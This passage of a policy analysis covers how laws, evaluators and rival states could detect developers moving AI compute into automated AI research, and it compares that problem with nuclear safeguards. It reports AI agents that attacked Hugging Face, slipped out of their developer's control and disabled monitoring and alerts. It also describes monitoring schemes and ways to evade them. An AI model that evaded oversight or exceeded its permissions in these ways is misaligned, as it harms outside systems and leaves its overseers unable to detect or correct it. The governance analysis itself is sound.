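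The public learns even less. A developer must publish a transparency report when it gives outsiders access to a new or substantially modified model, but not when it starts using the model itself. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they review their assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company running 300 research agents and one running 30,000 could each decide for itself whether its use was extensive.

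Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law, and these are capped at $1 million per violation. Renting the invented facility would cost $200,000 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour assumed for DeepSeek, so the maximum penalty equals five hours of rent. The ban on materially false or misleading statements may be a stronger deterrent, because the written record could embarrass a company for years. However, the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

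Nobody outside the company has to check the summaries. An earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, included third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it and SB 53 left the audits out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that role who noticed how many agents were working on the next model might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

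### New York and Illinois

According to Kwon and Casper's account of the act as of January 2026, New York's provisions on internal use are nearly identical. They also leave "extensive" use undefined. The main addition is that large developers must register by filing a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. This helps because a regulator can't demand records from a company it doesn't know about. But the register doesn't identify the models that developers run internally.

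New York's act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. But Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the New York act, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) names Illinois as another state whose framework SB 53 inspired. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, but only from 2028. An auditor with access to the developer's records might notice that the developer had started using a model for research, if the audit covered how models were used as well as safety procedures. A change made just after one audit could still go unexamined for most of a year.

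### Europe's question about model development

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to report a change of use. As quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it requires a report on a model to describe the model's past and expected use, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This covers work such as OpenAI's use of Codex to debug the training of new Codex releases.

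Developers that sign the code must also update the report when a model's capabilities change materially. Kwon and Casper note that the code's examples include access to more tools and inference compute, either of which can turn a model into a research system without changing its weights. But the developer decides whether a change has materially undermined its earlier case that the model is safe. A developer could add fifty small tools to a scaffold without updating the report if none of them seemed important alone.

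These detailed reports are for models on the European market. When a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's procedures and notice of serious incidents.

It is also disputed whether the EU's AI Act applies to purely internal models at all. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four readings under which it would:

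- The act covers companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which can include supplying it for their own use.
- It covers placing a system on the market, which might include making it available for the developer's own business in the EU.
- It covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and perhaps a foreign developer's European staff.
- It covers systems whose output is used in the EU, even if the systems run elsewhere.

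One objection is that the act treats models and systems differently. It refers to placing general-purpose models on the market, but not to putting them into service. Apollo Research replies that a model can't do much useful work until a developer builds it into a system with tools and permissions. A recital in the act's explanatory preamble treats a model inside such a system as being on the market once the system is in service.

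Developers might instead rely on two exemptions for research. The act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research thinks this exemption ends when internal use begins. The act also excludes systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. An experimental model built to study misbehaviour might qualify, but agents working on the next commercial product probably would not, because the act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. Kwon and Casper read this exemption the same way. But the European Commission could interpret it more broadly, and Apollo Research accepts that the act's application to internal models is still unsettled.

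All four readings require some connection with the EU, so a developer that kept its agents, its researchers and everything the agents produced in the United States would seem to fall outside them. The dispute matters less for a certified commercial model because it is probably on sale in Europe. If it is, and its developer has signed the code, it would need a detailed report anyway.

### Gaps between reports

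Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. They found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are less ambiguous because they define deployment as making a model available to a third party and cover internal use in separate provisions.

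A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, according to Kwon and Casper. But officials would first have to know which companies to ask, and a company that releases nothing may give them no reason to look. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment also applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

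Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem of timing with a model that its developer assesses in January. The developer then fine-tunes it every day in February and connects it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the developer's own criteria treated each change as immaterial, it has had nothing to disclose. The regulator then receives the quarterly summary without the underlying test results and has no independent way to check it.

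Charnock and colleagues propose more specific disclosures and discuss the risks of each:

| Kind of disclosure | Examples | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks; share of internal inference used by models doing privileged tasks | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own research |
| Usage | Tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Reveals proprietary methods and may attract public criticism |
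| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems and attempts to defeat them | Helps attackers or misaligned models avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access | May discourage companies from examining their own practices, or let them excuse weak practices by pointing to worse ones elsewhere |

They suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. That trigger would cover the day 44 example, though the developer would decide what was significant.

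Usage disclosures would reveal a change of use more directly than the other three kinds. But the four items that Charnock and colleagues choose for developers to prioritise include neither the list of tasks nor the share of internal inference. The closest item is the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. If that proportion fell from 90% to 20% in a year, outsiders could infer that people were checking less of the work, but not how many agents were doing it.

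Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because written claims can be used against them later. This may be true while the reports have few consequences, but an agreement that capped AI research would give developers much more reason to hide their research.

### Letting outsiders in

In 2026 METR examined the strongest models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Charnock and colleagues call this the first cross-company assessment of the risks of internal deployment. In mid-September Anthropic announced a more lasting arrangement that would give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes it as the field's first embedded evaluation partnership and reports that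 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar one.

An embedded evaluator could notice research agents spreading through a company's systems long before they appeared in a quarterly summary. Whether the evaluator would tell anyone depends on the terms of the arrangement. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, under which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

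Later that month, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. As NPR describes these pledges, a company could keep all of them without disclosing how much of its computing went to automated research.

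Outside evaluators also depend heavily on the companies. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before the model's release and got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. Embedded evaluators should have more time, but the company still controls their access.

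### What the company doesn't know

A report can only include what the developer has noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, after the attack was over.

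SB 53 might not have required a report of the attack. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the attack met that description.

Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to disclose a later discovery. In early October the company reported that agents it had deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents can disable monitoring, even an honest developer's log may be incomplete.

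Even a regulator with legal powers may struggle to get answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued the company on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint's description of OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

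No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But if Bonta is right, a subpoena in the company's home state produced little useful information in nearly two months.

### Changes proposed in California

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would go much further. They would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as an AI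 model designing its own successor without human input.

A less prominent recommendation would do more to reveal a change of use. It would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the owner of the invented facility moved half its chips to research agents, the disclosed amount would have to rise, whether or not the owner thought the move was dangerous. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that auditors would not rely for future work on the companies they examine.

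None of these recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office. Newsom has already signed bills that create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations. Federal law could override California's rules, and President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI.

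### What a foreign rival would see

Even if California adopted every recommendation and every developer complied, the Chinese government might learn very little. Under SB 53 as it stands, summaries about internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. The law lets the state pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents, but the report need not cover ordinary internal use.

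The law also leaves out some of the uses that would worry a rival most. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and its requirements don't apply where they strictly conflict with a developer's federal contract. A company could therefore follow the law while running research agents for a military project that its summaries didn't describe.

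A home regulator can at least threaten a developer with penalties and question its employees, which a foreign government can't do. The foreign government also has to consider that the developer's own government may be directing the forbidden work, so an assurance from that government's regulator would come from a party under suspicion. The United States, for example, would have this reason to doubt a Chinese regulator's assurances about a Chinese developer.

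The reports would be more useful to a rival if they declared things that its own inspectors could test. If a developer declared that research agents used 10% of a site's chip-hours, inspectors could compare that figure with the chip count and a sample of the site's records. SB 53 doesn't require developers to include such a figure in their summaries, and it doesn't give foreign inspectors a right to see the summaries.

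## Could rival states catch a change of use in time?

A figure for research agents' share of a site's chip-hours would help a foreign government only if a false figure were discovered in time to act. At the hypothetical facility, switching agents from customer service to research could take minutes. Nuclear inspectors face a similar deadline, because a state that takes plutonium from a civilian store needs only a limited time to make it into weapon parts.

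### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines two terms that inspectors use in planning. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming it has already built the facilities, tested the process and made all the other components. Plutonium that is already metal takes 7–10 days, pure plutonium compounds take one to three weeks, and plutonium in spent reactor fuel takes one to three months. Low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months.

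*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time. Monthly visits would be more than frequent enough for low-enriched uranium but too infrequent for plutonium metal, which a state could take the day after the inspectors left and make into weapon parts before they came back.

Seals and cameras cover the periods between visits. One kind of seal has a fibre-optic loop that nobody can open without interrupting the signal, and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and closing. Inspectors can read some of these seals remotely. If a seal is broken, IAEA inspectors measure the material again before concluding that any is missing, because someone may have broken the seal by accident or in an emergency.

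The records kept between visits also make it harder for an owner to hide a change of use just while inspectors are present. The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion includes borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors leave and replacing fuel with dummy fuel. The owner of the invented facility could try something similar by stopping the research agents on the day of a visit and running only customers' requests.

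States must also tell the IAEA about significant changes in how a nuclear facility operates. An AI agreement could copy this rule and require an owner to announce a change of use before making it. Inspectors who found an unannounced change would then have a violation to report, even if they couldn't yet establish what the agents were doing.

### No equivalent of 8 kg

Nuclear accounting is much harder to apply to AI models. If a store loses 8 kg of plutonium, inspectors can find the loss by measuring what remains. Copying the certified weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a perfect inventory of the declared site would not reveal the copy.

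Also, nobody knows how much automated research would give a state a decisive lead. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the value of research depends on what the researchers discover. Two hundred thousand agents might spend a month on ideas that fail, while a few hundred might find a much cheaper way to train the next model.

Negotiators could still pick a number, such as 10 million chip-hours of undeclared research, to treat as a significant quantity. The invented facility has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so it would pass that limit in a little over four days if the owner redirected every chip, or in almost 14 months if the owner redirected only 1% of them. The IAEA similarly distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in one action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes many small amounts. Catching abrupt diversion requires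 frequent checks, while catching protracted diversion requires an accurate running total because nothing would look wrong on any single day.

The limit of 10 million would help inspectors plan their visits, but the number would be a political choice. A state that stayed below it might still make an important discovery.

### Minutes, hours and fourteen days

Monitoring is timely if

time until the next check + time to examine the records + time to respond < time the forbidden work needs.

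The last of these varies enormously at the invented facility:

| Change | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Give running agents new instructions and access to research code | Minutes |
| Post-train the model with 1% of the base run's compute | About 10 hours |
| Post-train it with 5% | About 2 days |
| Repeat the base training run | 43 days |

The first row assumes that the model is already running and that the research code is ready for the agents to use.

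With a report every two weeks, a change could go unreported for up to 14 days, and auditors would then have to check the report. If they took another two weeks to read their sample of transcripts, a change made at the start of a reporting period could go unnoticed for 28 days. Rival states would still have 15 days to respond to a repeat of the base run, but the owner would have completed every other change in the table long before the 28 days were up.

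With the earlier split between agents and experiments, the facility's roughly 67,000 agents would do 45 million hours of research in 28 days, as many hours as 22,000 full-time employees work in a year. At the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, those 28 days would produce about nine months of ordinary progress.

If the agents' results were useful only in a new base model, inspectors watching for large training runs would get another chance to notice the change of use. They wouldn't get that chance if the agents had improved a scaffold or found a better method for a ten-hour post-training run.

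Faster checks are possible, but the fastest reveal little about purpose. In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security describes early research on distinguishing training from inference by chips' energy use and activity. These readings could be continuous and wouldn't expose the data on the chips.

The methods discussed in earlier sections could give warnings at roughly these speeds, if engineers can make them work:

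| Monitoring | Type | Earliest warning | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use, chip activity and traffic volume | Continuous | Minutes | Ask for an explanation and take more samples |
| Access to research code and training clusters | Continuous | Minutes | Hold the permission until someone checks it |
| Reruns of sampled outputs | Periodic, perhaps daily | About a day | Stop an unapproved model |
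| Purpose classifier on sampled records | Periodic | Hours to days | Demand more records or pause the disputed work |
| Compute allocation report | Every two weeks | Two to four weeks | Negotiate, impose penalties or reduce a later allowance |
| Site inspection | Perhaps yearly | Up to a year | Impose penalties for past conduct |

Monitoring equipment can record continuously even if inspectors check the records only at intervals. A network tap that copies fingerprints of every request, for example, gives no warning until someone examines a sample.

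Access records look like the most promising source of early warnings, because an automatic hold on new permissions could prevent a change of use rather than report it afterwards. However, an owner could openly grant an agent permission for harmless work and then give it a forbidden task. The hold also wouldn't help if the agents already had access.

### Faster warnings reveal more

Every check would also reveal something about the inspected state to its rival. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. It builds on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. In their account, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the rival that the state might exploit in a war.

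This problem is worse when forbidden work looks like permitted work and happens in the same places. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with the fermenters used in biotechnology. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits one may see valuable processes unrelated to weapons. They place frontier computing between the two. A large training cluster is easy to find, but it may do commercial, intelligence and military work.

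The article's main example is an agreement to declare training runs above a certain size. Monitoring how models are used would be more like inspecting dual-use equipment such as fermenters, because the same agents on the same chips can work on a billing page or a learning algorithm. Inspectors who count chips learn how much computing power a state has. Hourly usage records would also show them when its developers were busiest, and a breakdown by purpose would show what the developers were trying to do.

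More frequent checks would reveal more to rivals. A yes-or-no report every two weeks gives a rival 26 reports a year, while an hourly one gives 8,760. Each may disclose almost nothing alone, but the article warns that a series of them could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption and hiring data, and could store them to analyse later with better AI systems.

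The article proposes "filterability", which means designing the equipment so that the evidence of compliance comes out separately from the secrets. The inspected state must be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress gives a Cold War example in his conversation with Egan. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors X-rayed railcars leaving a Soviet missile factory. The images were detailed enough to show a missile's diameter, and so whether it was a banned type, but not sensitive parts of its design.

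Nobody has found an equivalent of the missile's diameter for AI research. A partial substitute would be a sealed classifier that checked the work every hour but sent a signal only when research passed the agreed limit. The rival would receive far fewer readings, but would have to trust that the classifier was still working when it sent no signal. The article predicts that domestic opponents of an agreement would use this sort of uncertainty to demand more assurance, which would bring back the original problem.

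It also suggests settling for a weaker bargain, in which each side warns the other about certain activities but neither agrees to a limit. This would suit changes of use fairly well, because a government could report that a developer had moved half its chips to research without admitting a violation, and the warning would still be useful even if it came a week late. But the leading state might refuse even that if it expected a short lead to become permanent, since a warning would only help its rival catch up.

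### Moving the chips to shared sites

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, the United States and China would accept much more exposure in return for stronger assurance. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country could send auditors to the other's sites. Companies would continue to train and sell models there, but under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries would raise at the same rate.

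A few companies design and make AI chips, so governments could order them to supply only licensed customers. Governments would find the existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres with very large power supplies. According to Alexander, the plan's verification supplement describes monitoring equipment that would take one to two years to prepare. He has recommended grants to organisations developing the equipment.

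The plan estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the earlier example of a country with 5 million chips, the untraced 1.5% would be 75,000 chips. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of that relative size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

That estimate also gives a rough idea of how quickly inspectors would have to notice cheating at the declared sites. If progress were proportional to the number of chips, and the hidden project needed exactly ten years, the same project on all the country's chips would take

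10 years × 0.015 = 0.15 years,

or about 55 days. It would probably take longer, because some experiments can't begin until others finish, and extra chips don't shorten that wait. But if auditors needed 28 days to notice, about half of the 55 days would be gone before anyone responded. Under Plan A, then, the declared sites need faster monitoring than the search for hidden chips does.

The requirement to prove what code is running may also be too narrow, because in the rules that Astral Codex Ten lists, it applies to data centres that train AI. The plan's auditors might well watch other sites too, but proving that a site runs its declared code would not show what the agents are being used for. Alexander calls the proposed deal "trustless", meaning that neither side could get away with cheating, but for a change of use, that depends on equipment that nobody has built yet.

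Séb Krier and other critics object mainly to the power such monitoring would give governments. Alexander acknowledges a different weakness, that the agreement might not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and he says the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore thinks the two countries should finish what they want to do under Plan A within a decade or two. If the agreement collapsed sooner, each government would know where the other's chips were, but nothing would stop either from switching its whitesites to AI research.

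### Military work

Governments would probably want to keep some of their computing outside any monitoring. Nuclear safeguards allow a similar exemption. A state that has put all its civilian nuclear material under IAEA safeguards can remove some of it for a permitted military use, such as fuel for naval reactors. The state must promise not to use the material in weapons and agree with the IAEA on when the exemption applies. Safeguards resume when the military use ends.

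The United States and China have accepted even less inspection than that. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA's conclusions covered only material in selected facilities. Their agreements also allow these states to withdraw material from safeguards. An AI agreement that covered every large data centre would require both governments to accept far more inspection than they do for nuclear material.

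An exemption for computing would also be easier to abuse. Inspectors can in principle measure nuclear fuel before it leaves safeguards and again when it returns. Suppose the invented facility lent 10,000 chips and a copy of the certified model to the military. All the chips could come back six months later, and inspectors could not tell whether up to 20,000 agents had spent the time planning supply routes or designing a better model.

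An agreement could limit the damage by counting every exempt chip as if it were doing AI research. If research were capped at 15% of a country's computing and the military exempted 5%, developers could use only 10% for research. Governments could still keep secret what the exempt chips were doing, but they would have less reason to exaggerate how much computing their armed forces needed. The rule wouldn't work with a complete ban on automated AI research, because there would be no allowance to subtract the exemption from.

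### When an alarm is ambiguous

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 100 sites, and one check in 100,000 wrongly reports a violation. Checking each site every two weeks would produce a false alarm about once every 38 years, while checking hourly would produce almost nine a year. If a real violation occurred once in ten years and the inspectors always caught it, about four in five alarms would be real with checks every two weeks, but only about one in 90 with hourly checks.

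The error rates are invented, and an hourly check might be less or more reliable than a fortnightly one. But a government that treated every hourly alarm as proof would usually be wrong. Treating alarms as proof would be especially dangerous in the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe, where rivals threaten to sabotage an AI project before it can finish. If a government thought it had only days left, it might attack before investigating. Even if a software fault had caused the alarm, the other side would then have a reason to retaliate.

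To reduce this danger, the parties could agree beforehand on reversible steps. They might start with a question through a direct channel, followed by extra samples and a temporary halt to the disputed work. Only a confirmed violation would lead to penalties. In the *Proving the Negative* example, the two governments likewise decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be.

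The halt could follow the IAEA's practice of isolating, or "freezing", unverified nuclear material until inspectors can measure it. For a change of use, inspectors could stop the disputed chips and preserve the logs, prompts and code while someone examined them. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, stopping the whole invented facility for a day would cost $4.8 million. Nine day-long false alarms a year would cost about $43 million, not counting the disruption to customers. Such halts would be expensive, but much less dangerous than sabotage.

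Plan A goes further than a negotiated halt because its chips would eventually run cryptographic software that let either government stop them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten. A government that feared a sudden breakthrough could then pause the work without damaging anything. But it could also shut down its rival's commercial services during an unrelated dispute, and a hacker who stole the keys might do the same. Requiring a joint technical body to approve any halt longer than a day would reduce that risk, but it would also give a cheating state a chance to delay the decision.

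Repeated false alarms might gradually lead inspectors to ignore alarms, and a cheating owner could encourage this by deliberately triggering harmless ones. The parties would therefore need to record the cause of each alarm and fix recurring faults.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to create a direct channel for AI incidents, but they have not agreed to verify each other's use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials on September 20, 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the channel at their Washington summit later that week, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments'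 statements, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China's State Council expected it in November.

The United States and China had not publicly settled when their agreed channel for AI incidents would start or which incidents would justify using it, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He said they would probably also need dedicated technical staff. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger.

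The two countries could also use such a channel to ask about an ambiguous alarm, if they ever agreed to monitor each other's data centres. For now, such monitoring isn't on the agenda Bessent set out on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. He didn't mention inspections, chip counts or monitoring of internal use.

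Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

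The most specific result of the talks concerns how AI is used. Bessent announced in a November 20 interview that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

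Inspecting a training run could not verify such a promise, because the same model can advise an officer or act without one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
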